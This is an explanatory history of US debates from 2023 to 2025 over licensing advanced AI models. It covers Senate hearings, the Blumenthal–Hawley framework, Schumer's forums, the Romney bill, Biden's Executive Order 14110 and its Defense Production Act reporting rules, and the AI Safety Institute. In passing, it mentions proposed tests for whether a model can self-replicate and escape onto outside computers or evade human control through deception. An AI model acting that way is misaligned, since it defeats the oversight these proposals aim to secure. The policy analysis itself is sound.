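# Why the United States did not create an AI licensing agency, 2023–2025

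## The 2023 proposals for a licensing agency

In 2023 a group of American senators and several leading AI companies proposed that the federal government license the most capable AI models. Under licensing, a company would need government permission, which officials could refuse or withdraw, before developing or releasing certain models. A Democrat and a Republican wrote the best-known version together, and OpenAI and Microsoft both endorsed licensing in testimony. Yet by the end of 2025 Congress had not created a licensing agency, and neither chamber had passed a bill to create one. The federal government relied instead on voluntary commitments, executive orders and existing agencies, while some states wrote their own AI laws.

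### What only Congress can create

A federal agency can require private companies to hold a licence only if a statute authorizes it. In that statute, Congress creates the agency, defines who needs a licence, and grants rulemaking power, the authority to issue regulations that bind private firms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants under such a statute. A president has a weaker tool, the executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies. A president can use an order to direct how an agency uses its existing powers but not to give it new ones, and a later president can revoke the order. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 worked within those limits.

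Most of the 2023 proposals were for an independent body. An agency is traditionally considered independent when Congress has placed it outside the cabinet departments and restricted the president's power to fire its heads. It is usually run by a commission whose members the president may remove only for causes such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and antitrust regulator, without cause. They overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect those members from removal.

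The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect members of any commission that wields executive power from removal without cause. The Court counts issuing regulations for private parties as executive power, and an AI licensing agency would issue such regulations. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before such a commission acts, which would give the other party some influence over it. The ruling came too late to explain what happened between 2023 and 2025, but the protections were already in doubt. In 2020 the Court had declined to extend the 1935 precedent to new situations, and in March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners without giving a cause that the statute recognised.

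### The hearing of 16 May 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law six months after the company released ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also testified. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

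Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards consisting of specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts, not only the company or the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

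Altman's prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), had been milder. It suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" together with incentives for compliance, but did not ask for a new American agency. The idea came up during questioning, when Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether an agency would be the simplest and most effective way to oversee the technology. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about one.

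Altman meant the licence to apply to few companies. He told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though regulators would have to change the figure as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and offered two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate a person's beliefs or behaviour, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. Read loosely, the first example covered the models of 2023, since Marcus had already cited research at the same hearing in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Altman plainly did not intend that. He told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what current models could do.

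Marcus based his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews drugs before companies may sell them. Before releasing a system to 100 million people, a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. The agency would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them. Marcus would have required review based on the scale of deployment, whereas Altman focused on the model's capabilities. Marcus thought this regulation probably needed a cabinet-level organisation with no other duties.

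Montgomery disagreed with both of them. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is highest, rather than regulation of the technology itself. When Graham asked if there should be an agency, she said she did not think so, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Hirono doubted that rules for particular uses would work for a general tool, since the same system can write jokes or material for election fraud. When Senator Cory Booker questioned her later, Montgomery agreed that she could also imagine a need for a specialised agency.

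The law firm Pillsbury listed four senators who supported an agency that day: Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Booker. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without permission. Booker pointed to the several federal agencies that regulate cars. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, while still in the House, and had concluded that Congress could never keep up with the speed of technology. Durbin hoped for "a great U.S. agency" but worried that it would have no control over AI from abroad.

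The two senators who would write the framework were less enthusiastic about a new agency. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had been his state's attorney general for twenty years, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

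### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Four months later, the pair published a plan that included both the agency and the lawsuits. They announced it on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year. The text from his office is an outline for a future bill, with one paragraph on licensing.

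Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The senators thus combined Altman's approach with something close to IBM's. But by naming GPT-4, they also included a model already on the market, and Altman had told Hirono that models of that kind did not need a licence.

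To hold a licence, a developer would register information about its models and maintain four programmes:

- risk management
- pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangers before release
- data governance, a term the senators did not define but which ordinarily covers how a developer collects and handles data
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", wording that leaves it unclear whether audits would continue after a company got its licence. It would cooperate with other enforcers. The senators, both former state attorneys general, asked only that Congress consider giving state attorneys general concurrent authority to enforce the rules. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would bind the body's staff, to guard against industry capture and the revolving door between regulator and company. The body would also report on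 AI's economic effects, including effects on employment, and keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

The senators kept Hawley's preference in the next section of the outline, which called for private rights of action that would let people harmed by an AI system sue the company themselves. They also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.

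Apart from its mention of GPT-4, the outline sets no threshold for computing power or capabilities. The senators did not say whether fees or appropriations would fund the body, whether one director or a commission would run it, or who would appoint them. The most serious gap is in the grounds for refusing a licence. All four conditions require a company to maintain programmes, and none sets a result that a model must achieve. A developer could test thoroughly, discover a dangerous capability, record it properly, and still meet every condition. Altman had proposed tests that a model must pass, and Marcus had proposed weighing benefit against harm. Without some such standard, a licence is close to registration with audits.

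Blumenthal invited others to help fill the gaps. At a hearing on 12 September 2023, he said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the outline to draw comment (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). The most prominent industry witness in favour was Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he supported the licensing regime and the independent body but conceded that "a large variety of hugely important details" remained to be worked out.

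### What a GPT-4-class developer would have had to do

A company that had trained a GPT-4-level model and wanted to sell access to it would register with the oversight body, file information about the model, and show the auditors its four programmes.

OpenAI already did some of what the framework would have required. Altman said the company spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release. Outside experts tested it for disinformation and for information useful in weapons proliferation, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary evaluation of its ability to act autonomously. The framework would have made such testing mandatory and allowed a government auditor to check it. The disclosure rules would have been a greater burden. The senators wanted developers to give users and business customers essential information about training data, and Marcus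 had complained in May that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was trained on.

After release, the developer would report serious incidents, tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and watermark or otherwise label deepfakes. Anyone the developer harmed could sue, and perhaps a state attorney general could too.

The outline does not specify when a developer would need its licence. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a plan to restrict work on such models to licensed companies, which suggests permission before training. Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023) quoted Smith comparing the licence to a driving licence, which a company would need before making its model or application available. This suggests permission before release. Officials licensing a developer before training could judge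 only the company and its procedures, because there would be no model to examine. Waiting until release would let them test the model, but by then the developer would have spent the money to build it, and it could be stolen. The senators also did not include a rule for models already in use, so OpenAI could not have known whether it had to withdraw GPT-4 while its application was pending.

### Objections and replies

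Hirono said in May that she could not imagine a licensing scheme able to regulate "the vastness of this game-changing tool". Altman agreed that labelling AI-generated images needs no licensing agency, and said licensing should wait for much more powerful systems. That is a fair defence of his own proposal but a weaker one of the framework, whose second category covers any model used in a high-risk situation. Depending on how Congress defined that phrase, one office might have had to judge police cameras, hiring software and medical tools as well as frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

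The case for relying on existing agencies starts with the fact that those uses already have regulators. Montgomery argued in May that waiting for a new agency might slow action on present harms. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware replied that the existing agencies lack resources and many of the legal powers they need, and she agreed. At the September hearing, William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, said that existing laws already govern many AI applications by sector, and that high-risk sectors could add licensing where necessary. Blumenthal replied that general laws do not remove the need for specific ones. He pointed out that the country regulates drug safety and still has separate protections for medical devices. Smith thought the two approaches were compatible, with a central agency handling certain things and many other agencies and the courts handling the rest.

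Coons's point supports giving existing agencies more money and power at least as well as it supports creating a new one. The better argument for a dedicated agency came from Montgomery herself, who acknowledged to Graham that no agency regulates the technology itself. A bank regulator can act when a bank uses a model to refuse loans, but no agency is responsible for a finished general-purpose model that no bank, hospital or police force has yet used.

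People on every side, including some who wanted the agency, suspected that licences would protect incumbents. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that only the big players could comply, while nothing really changed. Two of the biggest companies were among those asking for licences. Smith went further than the senators and proposed requiring developers of highly capable models to run them on licensed cloud infrastructure, and Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of cloud computing. Altman replied that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, leaving room for start-ups and independent researchers. The framework included conflict-of-interest rules and allowed private lawsuits, which would not depend on the regulator's willingness to act. Marcus did not think lawsuits could replace an agency, because litigation can take a decade and existing law has gaps.

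These replies address only part of the concern. Conflict-of-interest rules restrain officials who hope for industry jobs, but they don't reduce the cost of compliance. A threshold exempts a small company only until it builds something good enough to challenge the leaders, which is when the exemption would help competition most. However, Altman later opposed requiring approval before release, which is some evidence against the view that licensing was a scheme to entrench OpenAI.

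Licensing would give an agency less control over open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A company like Altman's keeps the parameters on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. An open-weight developer can test a model just as thoroughly before publication, but afterwards it cannot see most of what users do, which severely limits incident reporting. It also cannot recall the copies, so withdrawing its licence would achieve little. Dally argued more broadly at the Senate Judiciary Committee's September hearing that software can cross borders at the press of a button, many foundational models are already open, and no nation or company controls a chokepoint.

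Altman's threshold would have exempted most open models, though he admitted that a smaller model can still cause great harm. Marcus was less willing to exempt them. He cited Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave language models access to the internet and the ability to write code, as a product that should need an outside agency's approval before release. Altman had told Durbin in May that a chokepoint might exist in the chip supply chain, given the small number of competitive processors. Nvidia, which sells those processors, had its own reasons to deny this. Controlling chips would help a regulator limit who can train a large model, but not restrict a model that someone has already published, and the senators' outline contains no separate rule for that case.

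## The Senate forums and the bills that stalled

On 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal invited comments on his framework, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, began a separate process. He brought technology executives and some of their critics to a closed meeting with more than sixty senators. It was the first of nine "AI Insight Forums", which ran until December and drew more than 150 experts. Schumer organised them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The majority leader decides which bills reach the Senate floor, so a licensing bill would have needed Schumer's support or at least his tolerance.

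### How the forums worked

In an ordinary committee hearing, senators take turns questioning witnesses in public. At the first forum, each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a group discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI*). The public could not watch, but the organisers later published the attendees' names and links to their written statements.

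The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, explained that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". They wanted to educate their colleagues and to have experts who rarely meet challenge one another candidly. The forums were meant to supplement hearings, which continued. But no committee was responsible for deciding whether the country needed an AI regulator, and for a few months the forums came closest to filling that role.

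Hawley refused to attend the first forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He asked why senators would invite the biggest monopolists to advise Congress and then shut the public out. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion. Union and civil rights leaders also attended, but the only academic was Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley. The later guest lists were more varied. At least four professors attended the October session on innovation, along with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the head of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

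Schumer began the first forum by asking whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. According to the Senate Democrats' *Transcript* of his remarks to reporters, everyone raised a hand. That is weak evidence of agreement, because someone who wanted only better enforcement of existing law could also have raised a hand. Participants disagreed about licensing. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* quotes him as saying that some had mentioned licences and testing, "but no consensus emerged yet". The participants included Altman and Smith, who had both endorsed licences, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who opposed licensing, as Montgomery had in May. Elon Musk said the important thing was to have a referee, and afterwards he thought Congress would probably create a regulatory agency. Schumer called the agency one of the biggest questions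 the senators had to answer.

The forum produced one specific number, a participant's proposal to spend $32 billion on AI innovation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told Roll Call that the participant was Eric Schmidt. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body.

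### The roadmap of May 2024

The working group published its conclusions, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024, almost exactly a year after Altman's hearing. The senators kept Schmidt's figure, calling for non-defence spending on AI to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, and credited it to his commission.

They were far less definite about regulation. They wrote that consumer protection and civil rights laws need to apply "consistently and effectively" to AI. They said committees should look for gaps in those laws, make sure regulators can get the information they need to enforce them, and, if necessary, add requirements for particular high-risk uses. This is close to what Montgomery had argued for in 2023, and Krishna promised that IBM would help carry out the roadmap.

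The senators encouraged companies with the most capable models to test them in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, but did not propose making this compulsory. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, which was also Altman's preferred basis for a licence, and to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". That left open whether such a requirement should exist, who would do the evaluating, and what would happen to a model that did badly. The senators wanted more money for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department with no power to regulate. They proposed neither a new agency nor a licence, and did not discuss the case for either.

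In the bolder section on national security, the senators asked committees to determine when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, using approaches like the one that governs nuclear weapons data. Such a rule would restrict a developer more than any licence proposed in 2023, but here too the senators asked for a framework without offering one. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objected that the idea addressed overhyped apocalyptic risks.

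*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, said the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end", already reduced by compromise. Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said it lacked a vision for lasting oversight and repeated his organisation's call for an expert digital regulator. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the senators had not called for "a one-size-fits-all federal agency".

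AI Now's directors called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. The roadmap came eight months after the first forum and less than six months before the election. That month, the law firm Steptoe predicted that little would pass. Schumer planned to let each committee write its own bills, but the committees had other priorities, few legislative days remained, and standalone bills are hard to move through the Senate. Negotiators would also be reluctant to attach major AI provisions to must-pass legislation such as the annual defence bill, for fear of sinking it.

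It is much harder to show that Schumer intended the delay. The forums did not prevent Blumenthal and Hawley from turning their outline into a bill. The working group had also set out to find areas of consensus, and Schumer himself said licensing was not one, so a document limited to consensus was bound to leave it out. The House's bipartisan task force on AI separately reached a similar position in December 2024, when it recommended regulating incrementally, sector by sector.

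### The bills for a review office

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework apparently never became a bill in the Congress that ended in January 2025. Some news reports in 2023 called it legislation, but in October 2024 *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) still listed it among "plans". Two months later, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed a different proposal as "the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI". The group followed the subject closely and is unlikely to have written that if a licensing bill already existed.

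Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December 2024 with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, headed by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The sponsors limited the bill to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from future advanced models, which they considered extreme risks. According to FedScoop, the office would write a "take-home test" that developers could use to evaluate their own systems.

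Romney's office would have been less independent than the body Blumenthal and Hawley wanted, since it would have sat within a cabinet department. But it would have been stronger in one respect, because the bill included a ban on deploying risky models, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The 2023 framework had no such ban. The summary also describes mandatory standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Whatever the bill calls it, a government office that can stop a release because of what a model can do has the central power of a licensing agency.

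The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no action after the introduction. The bill died when the Congress ended fifteen days later, and Romney retired. The sponsors can't have expected a vote in that time; more likely they wanted a text that others could take up. Nobody had done so by February 2025, when *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) noted that the bill was not scheduled for reintroduction.

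Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Instead of the independent body they had sought earlier, their bill would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already do nuclear weapons work. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, and could not deploy a system unless they did. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The ban on deployment would apply only to developers who refused to cooperate, so officials could learn that a model was dangerous and still lack a clear power to block it. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

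### Where AI bills stopped

Many other AI bills failed alongside these proposals. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 AI bills from the Congress of 2023 to 2025. Democrats sponsored 99. Committees reported out only 17, and none became law. The previous Congress had considered 75 AI bills and enacted six.

Congress passed unusually few bills in those two years, about 3 per cent compared with 7 per cent in the previous Congress. At a 3 per cent rate, four or five of the 150 AI bills would have become law. Fewer did, but the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much. Congress also put some AI provisions into the defence authorisation act of December 2024, mostly on the Pentagon's own workforce and use of the technology, but none regulated AI companies in general.

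Totals vary with what researchers count as an AI bill. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites 181 for 2023 alone, up from 88 in 2022. The bottleneck looks much the same in another dataset, which Khan, Rushdi and Akengin compiled for a student-led conference poster. They followed 150 bills introduced between 2017 and August 2025:

| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
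| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| Expired without action, or no action after introduction | 40 |
| Reached the calendar but got no vote | 13 |
| Passed | 3 |
| Declined or otherwise ended | 5 |

None of the three bills that passed concerned AI safety. The poster gives an "action rate", the share of bills that either passed or lost, of 4.23 per cent, but its counts imply about 2.7 per cent.

Bills also stalled after leaving committee. At a hearing in May 2025, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the committee had approved seven bills the year before, but that they got "stuck in the lame duck", the session after the election (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). The bills she described dealt with technical standards, scholarships and small businesses. She suggested that the committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, had not been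 ready to negotiate. Opposition to licensing cannot be the whole explanation, because bills that did not require licenses also failed.

Congressional staff gave Carvão and colleagues several other reasons. Members saw no crisis that forced them to act, majorities in both chambers were narrow, and many members worried about slowing American companies in a race with China. Some staff also doubted the idea of a central regulator. One said it made little sense for a single AI body to regulate a system that makes healthcare decisions.

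### What Altman said in 2023 and 2025

Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported that Altman's 2023 call for licensing began "I would form a new agency". Two years later he testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee. Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

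Cruz's question was loaded, since few people would defend heavy-handed regulation. Altman could consistently oppose a broad licence and still support the narrow one he had proposed in 2023. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of its going too far as he learned "how the world works". He told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

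Still, a licence is prior approval, and Altman made no exception for the most capable models. Later in the hearing he complained that OpenAI's products reached Europe late because models there must go through a long process before release. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during President Trump's term. He had tied licensing to that milestone in 2023, so by his own test the case for a licence had grown stronger. Yet the statement mentions neither a licence nor an agency, and is mostly about infrastructure and American leadership.

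Smith also changed his position, though he did not give up on federal review of models before release. At the 2025 hearing he agreed with Altman and warned that "pre-approval requirements", including state ones, would slow innovation. But he also spoke of letting the federal government lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews".

The politicians' positions had also shifted. Less than five months after two Democrats co-sponsored Romney's bill, Schatz told the witnesses that he didn't think anyone, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style pre-approval.

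By June 2026 Altman had settled on a position between those he took at the two hearings. He asked Congress to pay for more AI testing at the Commerce Department and to hire specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing, not to require model approvals*. He also urged members to reject any requirement that companies get federal approval before releasing a model. President Trump had just asked developers to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before full release. Altman's plan kept most of the technical work he had proposed in 2023 but removed the government's power to refuse a licence based on the results.

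### Lobbying

The Next Web reported that Altman lobbied against mandatory approval for his company in meetings in June 2026, but it relied on unnamed people familiar with his message, and the meetings took place after the agency proposals had stalled. The strongest evidence for 2023 to 2025 is what executives said publicly, including Krishna's opposition at the first forum and the testimony of May 2025. Lobbying disclosures provide limited evidence because federal law requires companies to report what they spend and which issues they lobby on, but not which side they take.

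One congressional staff member told Carvão and colleagues that bills do not usually pass "over the wishes of major actors", including the big industry groups. A Senate policy adviser thought industry's support or opposition was perhaps the most important factor. A former Senate aide believed that doing nothing suited the companies. Several people held these informed opinions independently, but they describe industry's general influence and do not show that a particular company stopped a particular bill.

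The industry figures in the same study disagreed. They complained of conflicting state rules and wanted clear federal standards, but most opposed creating a new agency and preferred to rely on existing regulators. The lead author, Paulo Carvão, is a former IBM executive, so his interviewees may not fully represent the industry. But their preference matches what Krishna and Montgomery had said in public.

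No licensing bill reached the floor. The 2023 framework remained an outline, and Romney's bill expired fifteen days after it was introduced. If lobbying mattered, it did so before that stage, by discouraging senators from drafting a bill, sponsoring it or giving it floor time, and that kind of influence leaves few records. A recent precedent is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which senators of both parties backed in 2021. It would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, some lawmakers had their own doubts about its effects, and it expired without a Senate floor vote.

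## How two administrations relied on existing agencies

While Schumer's forums were still meeting, President Biden gave existing agencies the job of overseeing AI through *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on 30 October. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 tasks in it for over 50 federal bodies. Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, later defended the order in the House. He said that when one branch fails to act, it creates a vacuum that almost demands action from the others, according to the legal website Just Security.

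Biden mostly gave agencies tasks close to what they already did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's science and standards body, would write guidelines for testing models. The Energy Department would build tools to check whether a model's answers could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Treasury would advise banks on AI and cybersecurity, and the State Department would speed up visas for AI specialists. A new White House council, with 28 members from across the government, would coordinate the work.

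In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden defined "agency" to exclude independent agencies such as the FTC, and only encouraged them to help. The order therefore required nothing of the regulators that might have had the most to do with AI companies.

### What developers had to report

Most of the tasks produced guidance, plans or reports, but Section 4.2 placed a duty on private companies. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term roughly meant a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, health or the economy. Biden's examples were models that find and exploit software flaws, evade human control through deception, or make weapons of mass destruction easier to build.

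Since nobody can be sure what a model will do before training it, the White House also set provisional thresholds based on computing power, counted in operations, or single steps of arithmetic:

- For most models, the duty applied above 10²⁶ operations in training.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it applied above 10²³.
- Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal connections, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

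A cluster at that last threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the maximum. Researchers cited by Harris and Jaikaran estimated that GPT-4 was just under the threshold for models. If so, Biden's threshold excluded a model that Blumenthal and Hawley had named as an example of what needed a licence.

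A developer had to tell the Commerce Department about its current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, and how it protected the training and parameters from theft or tampering. It also had to submit its red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, this meant results from any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

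Altman had proposed that a model must pass a test for self-replication before release. Under section 4.2, a company only had to report the result. A developer that found its model could copy itself onto outside computers would have met its obligation by reporting this, and could then have released the model. The department could demand answers, but section 4.2 gave it no way to delay a release or set a passing mark, so the duty was compulsory but did not amount to licensing.

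### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden needed a statute to support even this limited duty, and he chose the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Its best-known powers are in Title I, which lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Biden relied instead on Title VII, which covers gathering information. Section 705 of that title lets the president demand reports and inspect records as needed to administer the act, including to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

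Republicans soon objected to this use of the Defense Production Act. In February 2024 the attorneys general of twenty states wrote to the Commerce Department that the act was meant to promote production and gave no authority to act as gatekeeper for a new technology. Nancy Mace of South Carolina raised their letter the next month at a House Oversight Committee hearing, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), and called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". She said that the country was not at war and that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had no logical end.

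*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) gave the fullest legal version of the argument. Mehra conceded that Section 705 is broadly worded, but the president may use it only to carry out the act, and presidents have used the act mainly to secure physical goods such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply. She thought a court might require a clear connection between the reports and national defence, or apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges doubt that Congress granted a power of great economic or political importance unless it clearly granted it.

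Mehra's case is stronger against the order as a whole than against section 4.2. The passages she quotes on bias, lost jobs and labelling AI content come from Biden's opening statements of purpose. The information requested under section 4.2 concerns stolen models, biological weapons and software exploits, which are much closer to national defence. Her suspicion that officials wanted this information to help them design later regulation was better founded.

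Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, defended the order. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and section 705 does not limit the government to a single survey. Presidents of both parties had also used the act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock accepted that continuous reporting was new, since officials had mainly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry. He thought critics could fairly call that bad policy but would have more trouble showing it was unlawful.

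Bullock seems to have the stronger argument on the text. No court settled the question, because a challenge would probably have had to come from a company subject to the reporting duty, and the leading developers did not object to it in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of every quarter. OpenAI wanted limits on what the government could ask and how it could use the answers.

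### The rule that was never finished

The Commerce Department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The bureau sent a compulsory survey to selected companies on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Any company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have to notify the bureau each quarter. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Bullock noted that companies could face civil and criminal penalties if they failed to comply.

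The bureau tied the rule closely to defence, arguing that manufacturers of military equipment would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know which models were reliable and which an enemy could disable or manipulate. It expected the rule to cover at most fifteen companies, all well funded, and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. For fifteen companies, that would be about 330 hours each, a small burden given their funding.

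In October 2024 Bullock predicted that the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped them. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office and revoked the executive order it was based on. But Congress had not changed section 705, and an older executive order still delegated its powers to the Commerce Department, so a later president could revive the reporting requirements without a new law.

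### The AI Safety Institute

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) was the closest thing the Biden administration had to a dedicated AI agency. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST after the October 2023 order to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. NIST does not regulate companies, and the institute could not require developers to submit models or stop a release.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements, which the companies could decline. This arrangement provided much of the outside testing that Altman had called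 for in 2023, but only for companies that cooperated, since those that did not sign had no obligation to the institute.

The institute was also easy to change because officials had created it by administrative decision, without a statute of its own. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that a department could alter its remit or abolish it in the same way. The group put the institute's 2024 funding at $10 million, less than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had announced for similar bodies. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House task force on AI, tried to give the institute a legal basis in 2024 and promised in February 2025 to try again.

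### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also revoked many other Biden orders and contained no replacement policy on AI.

Three days later, Trump set out a new policy in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and asked his advisers for a plan to maintain American leadership. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory (2025), which tracks AI laws and policies, agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

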